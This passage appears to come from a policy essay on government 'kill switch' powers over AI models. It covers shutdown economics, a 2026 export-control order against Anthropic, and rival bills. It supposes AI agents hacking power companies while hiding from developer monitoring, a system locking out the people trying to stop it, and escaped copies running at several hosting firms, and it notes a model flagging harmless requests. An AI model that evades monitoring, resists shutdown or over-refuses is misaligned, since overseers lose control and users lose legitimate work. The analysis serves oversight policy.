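A company that stops its model loses income, while much of the harm from leaving it running may fall on outsiders. Suppose a shutdown would cost a developer $10 million, and leaving the model on carries a 5% chance of $1 billion in damage to other people. Suppose also that those people would recover a tenth of their losses in court. Then:

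expected harm to others = 0.05 × $1 billion = $50 million

expected cost to the developer = 0.1 × $50 million = $5 million

A developer that considers only its own finances will leave the model running, even though stopping it would prevent harm five times as large as the cost of stopping it.

Hugging Face was an outsider of this kind in July 2026. According to *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), OpenAI's models roamed the internet unchecked for four days. A regulator could also have combined what the two companies knew and might have traced the attack to OpenAI sooner.

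Stricter liability might achieve the same result without giving the government the power to order a shutdown. If the developer in the example had to pay the full $50 million, it would shut down the model without being ordered to. But damages are paid years after the harm, and a company may be unable to pay for a catastrophe.

### The order of 12 June 2026

A US government order has already caused one shutdown, when Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order came in a letter at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on a Friday and gave no details of the security concern. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that the Commerce Department can use such letters to require an export licence immediately, without the public consultation that normally precedes a rule. The government had never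 before enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

The two sides disagree about the facts. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner had got past Fable 5's safeguards in a way that could make a cyberweapon work, and that Anthropic refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the method had found only a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic, rents it computing power and competes with it.

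### Vague triggers and political misuse

Klaassen and Frazier (2026) object in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that lawmakers have left it "dangerously unclear" who would order a stop, what it would shut off and when it would be justified. Their concern also applies to California's plan, which Governor-elect Xavier Becerra supports, because a stop would be triggered when a company refuses to contain its system.

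It is hard to define what should trigger a shutdown. Huxiu's *AI Kill Switch 法案* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the federal bill, points out that a shutdown triggered only after deaths or losses comes too late to prevent them, while one triggered by every anomaly may interrupt essential work. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* asks whether the government could now shut down an AI company whenever a vulnerability is found, since all software has them. Supporters of a statute can reply that it would at least set out the grounds in advance, which the June letter did not.

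Huxiu's more practical suggestion is to set fixed limits on particular actions, such as a maximum payment or a delay before a critical operation. These limits apply without anyone having to decide whether an AI system is "out of control". The bank's limit on record changes works this way. The more harm such limits prevent, the less often anyone has to consider a general shutdown.

Concern about political misuse grew because the June order followed an earlier dispute. The Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Axios reports that federal judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the label. By September a court had struck it down, according to Faegre Drinker's *Artificial Intelligence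 Briefing* (2026).

This history led some people to suspect that the government had singled out Anthropic again in June. It doesn't prove a political motive, and the government lifted the controls after 18 days. But Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls” Directive* noted that officials had published neither the order nor their reasons, so the public couldn't check whether the motive was political.

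Goitein (2025), in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*, finds surprisingly little abuse of US emergency powers before 2019, apart from some economic sanctions powers, and much more since. The Cato Institute argues that courts have often deferred too much to the president in emergency powers cases. Judicial review is therefore a weak safeguard unless judges examine the evidence themselves. Published reasons, the same criteria for every company and an automatic end date would also help prevent abuse of shutdown orders. The U.S. House text of the AI Kill Switch Act requires a report to Congress on every order but does not require a public report.

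### Damage to people who depend on the model

In their briefing on kill switches, Feldgoise and colleagues warn that broader measures may cause more disruption. A hospital that has cut its night staff because an AI system sorts incoming messages could miss an urgent one after a shutdown. Bruce (2026) reports in *The AI ‘kill switch’ is becoming a design requirement at health systems* that some hospitals now prepare for this by designing the stop before an AI tool goes into use.

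A stop meant to improve security can also weaken it. Elly Rostoum of the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) argues that the June order hurt people who defend computer systems because they use models like Fable 5 to find and fix flaws. Katie Moussouris, a security expert whom Anthropic had asked to assess the disputed research, reached the same conclusion. Attackers could still use other models in the meantime.

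The federal bill would require Homeland Security to consider possible disruption to critical infrastructure when it writes its general rule, but not when it issues an order. An order would have to be proportionate to the incident, but that doesn't require the department to weigh the disruption the order itself would cause. Congress could fix this by requiring the department to check, before ordering a full shutdown, which essential services use the model.

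### Attackers who seize the stop

CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* compares the bill to a 1990s US plan for an encryption chip with built-in government access, and warns that mandatory kill switches would threaten the security of critical infrastructure. Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) makes a similar argument and also raises the problem of an AI system that has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked out the people trying to stop it.

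The comparison with the chip is only partly fair. Developers can already cut off their customers, as Anthropic did within hours, and under the bill the company would carry out the order itself, so the government would not need its own shutdown control. An attacker would have to break into the company's controls, which are already a target, or deceive the company with a forged order. A company can guard against forgery by calling the department back on a number it already has. If a later rule gave officials direct remote control, the objection would be much stronger. The case of the locked-out developer is a reason to have an independent way to stop the system, for example through the company that runs the data centre.

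### The same emergency under two designs

Suppose that on a Friday evening, agents running on a widely used model start breaking into electricity companies' computers and hiding this from the developer's monitoring. The developer blames one customer's faulty program and wants to cut off only that customer, while officials want to shut down the whole model.

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a shutdown order would take effect before it was reviewed. The draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, which Politico published in October 2026, would require a court's decision first. *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) and *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describe the draft's main terms.

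| | AI Kill Switch Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The Secretary of Homeland Security | A federal judge, after a petition from the Commerce Department |
| What the government must establish | An incident has occurred, for which hiding from the monitoring is enough | A foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people |
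| When the model stops | Once the company carries out the order | After the judge has ruled |
| If officials are slow to prove their case | The model is already off | The break-ins continue |
| If officials are wrong | The model stays off during the review | The model stays on if the judge refuses |

The draft would let the government act before any harm had occurred, but only against a possible disaster, while the Kill Switch Act covers much smaller incidents, but only after one has happened.

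*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) explains that the judge would decide without deferring to the department and would have to weigh the harm a shutdown would do. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft has no instruction to weigh the harm of leaving the model on. Anthropic has promised to rewrite the part of the draft that overrides state laws, and its head of federal affairs suggested that future proposals would address some of the other criticism. The company supports a government power to block unsafe models, provided the process is transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

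Which design does less harm depends on how likely the alarm is to be real and how long a mistake lasts. Let p be the probability that the alarm is real, and D the hours that a court decision would take. Let H be the harm per hour that a justified stop prevents, after subtracting the disruption it causes. Let C be the cost per hour of a mistaken stop, and F the hours until someone lifts it. An immediate order does less harm on average if:

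p × H × D > (1 − p) × C × F

If the court needs 48 hours, the alarm must be at least this likely to be real:

| How long a mistaken order lasts | If H equals C | If H is ten times C |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 33% | 5% |
| 5 days | 71% | 20% |
| 18 days, the length of the June controls | 90% | 47% |

The five-day row roughly matches what would happen under the Kill Switch Act if the company asked for reconsideration immediately and the department corrected its mistake on the last day. Fast review makes immediate orders much easier to justify. A good compromise would be an order that takes effect at once and lapses after 24 hours unless a judge extends it.

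The calculation assumes that the judge is always right, which is doubtful after one day of technical argument. It also treats p as known, although the two sides would probably dispute p more than anything else. In June, officials would presumably have put it high and Anthropic close to zero.

### What a shutdown order cannot reach

If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable computers can run a copy, and the developer can't recall it. Barnett and colleagues warn that this spread could make controlling models impossible. Rep. Ted Lieu bases his case for urgency on "closed-weight" models, which stay on the developer's servers (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). A central switch can't shut down every copy of an open-weight model, but a local switch can still work where a copy is used. If the bank ran an open-weight model,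 closing its gateway would still cut the agent off from customers' records.

A national shutdown order also applies only within that country's borders. Britain's government rejected calls for a kill switch in September 2026, and Hale (2026), in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, reports the argument that American systems would overtake the country anyway. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue that U.S. export controls cannot stop advanced AI from spreading. These are good reasons not to rely on one country's switch to prevent a global catastrophe, but weaker reasons to go without one, since a model on a British server can harm people in Britain.

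An agent that escapes its developer may run at several companies at once. Feldgoise and colleagues expect that responding to such a case would take a combination of broad measures and more coordination than blocking one malicious customer. If copies are running at six hosting companies, and each independently has a 90% chance of acting within an hour, the chance that all six act in time is 53% (0.9⁶). One remaining copy may be enough to continue the attack. Shutting down the model also doesn't undo payments or recall messages that other systems have already accepted.

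### When the bank loses its model

If the bank's agent had been running on Fable 5 on Friday 12 June, it would probably have stopped during the night, because the letter arrived at 11:21 p.m. Frankfurt time. The scoring model, which runs separately, would have kept working. Applicants would have kept sending documents all weekend to a mailbox that nobody was reading.

A more precise order would not have helped this bank. The actual order applied to foreign persons worldwide, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), so a German bank would have lost access even if Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality. Sorting them might have kept American hospitals connected. When the government partly relaxed the controls in late June, it let more than 100 US companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 first. The bank should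 therefore plan for an outage lasting weeks.

It has three possible fallbacks:

- **An older model from the same provider.** Anthropic's other models stayed available in June, so this would have worked, but an order against the whole company would remove it too.
- **A model from another company.** This protects against an order aimed at one provider. The bank has to test the second model in advance and include it in the impact assessment.
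- **Its own staff.** They need access to the agent's mailbox, a list of unfinished cases and recent practice.

Staff at this bank could manage during an 18-day outage. At 400 applications a week, about 1,030 would arrive in that time. If a person takes 40 minutes to do the agent's share of each one, that is about 690 hours of work, or three and a half hours for each of the 200 loan officers. The same outage would be far more serious at a bank that had already dismissed half its loan officers.

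The switch to a second model should not be automatic. If a legal order makes the provider's model unavailable, another model can safely take over. But if an operator has stopped the agent because it was entering wrong incomes, an automatic fallback would restart the faulty agent on a different model. The gateway should therefore keep the agent suspended until one key holder has confirmed the reason for the stop and another has approved the restart.

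Early notice would shorten the gap. The bank's contract should require the provider to phone the on-call key holder as well as send an email, and to say which models are affected and which remain available. The bank can't count on a warning before the stop, so it also needs its own alert if the model stops responding. Once it learns of a stop, the bank should tell applicants that replies will take longer and extend any mortgage offers that would expire because of the delay.

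The bank should test the model again before using it again. The Stack's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Fable 5 returned with stricter safeguards and a warning that it would probably flag harmless coding requests more often. The lending agent writes little code, but a changed filter could still block an ordinary payslip, and a day of test cases would show whether it does.

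Finally, the bank should rehearse losing access to the model provider as well as stopping the agent. Once a year, it could cancel its own key to the model on a Friday evening, without telling the loan officers, and restore access on Monday afternoon. A manager who knows about the exercise should watch the mailbox for urgent cases. The bank would then know how long it took someone to notice, whether the staff could find the unfinished applications, and how many applicants had received no reply.
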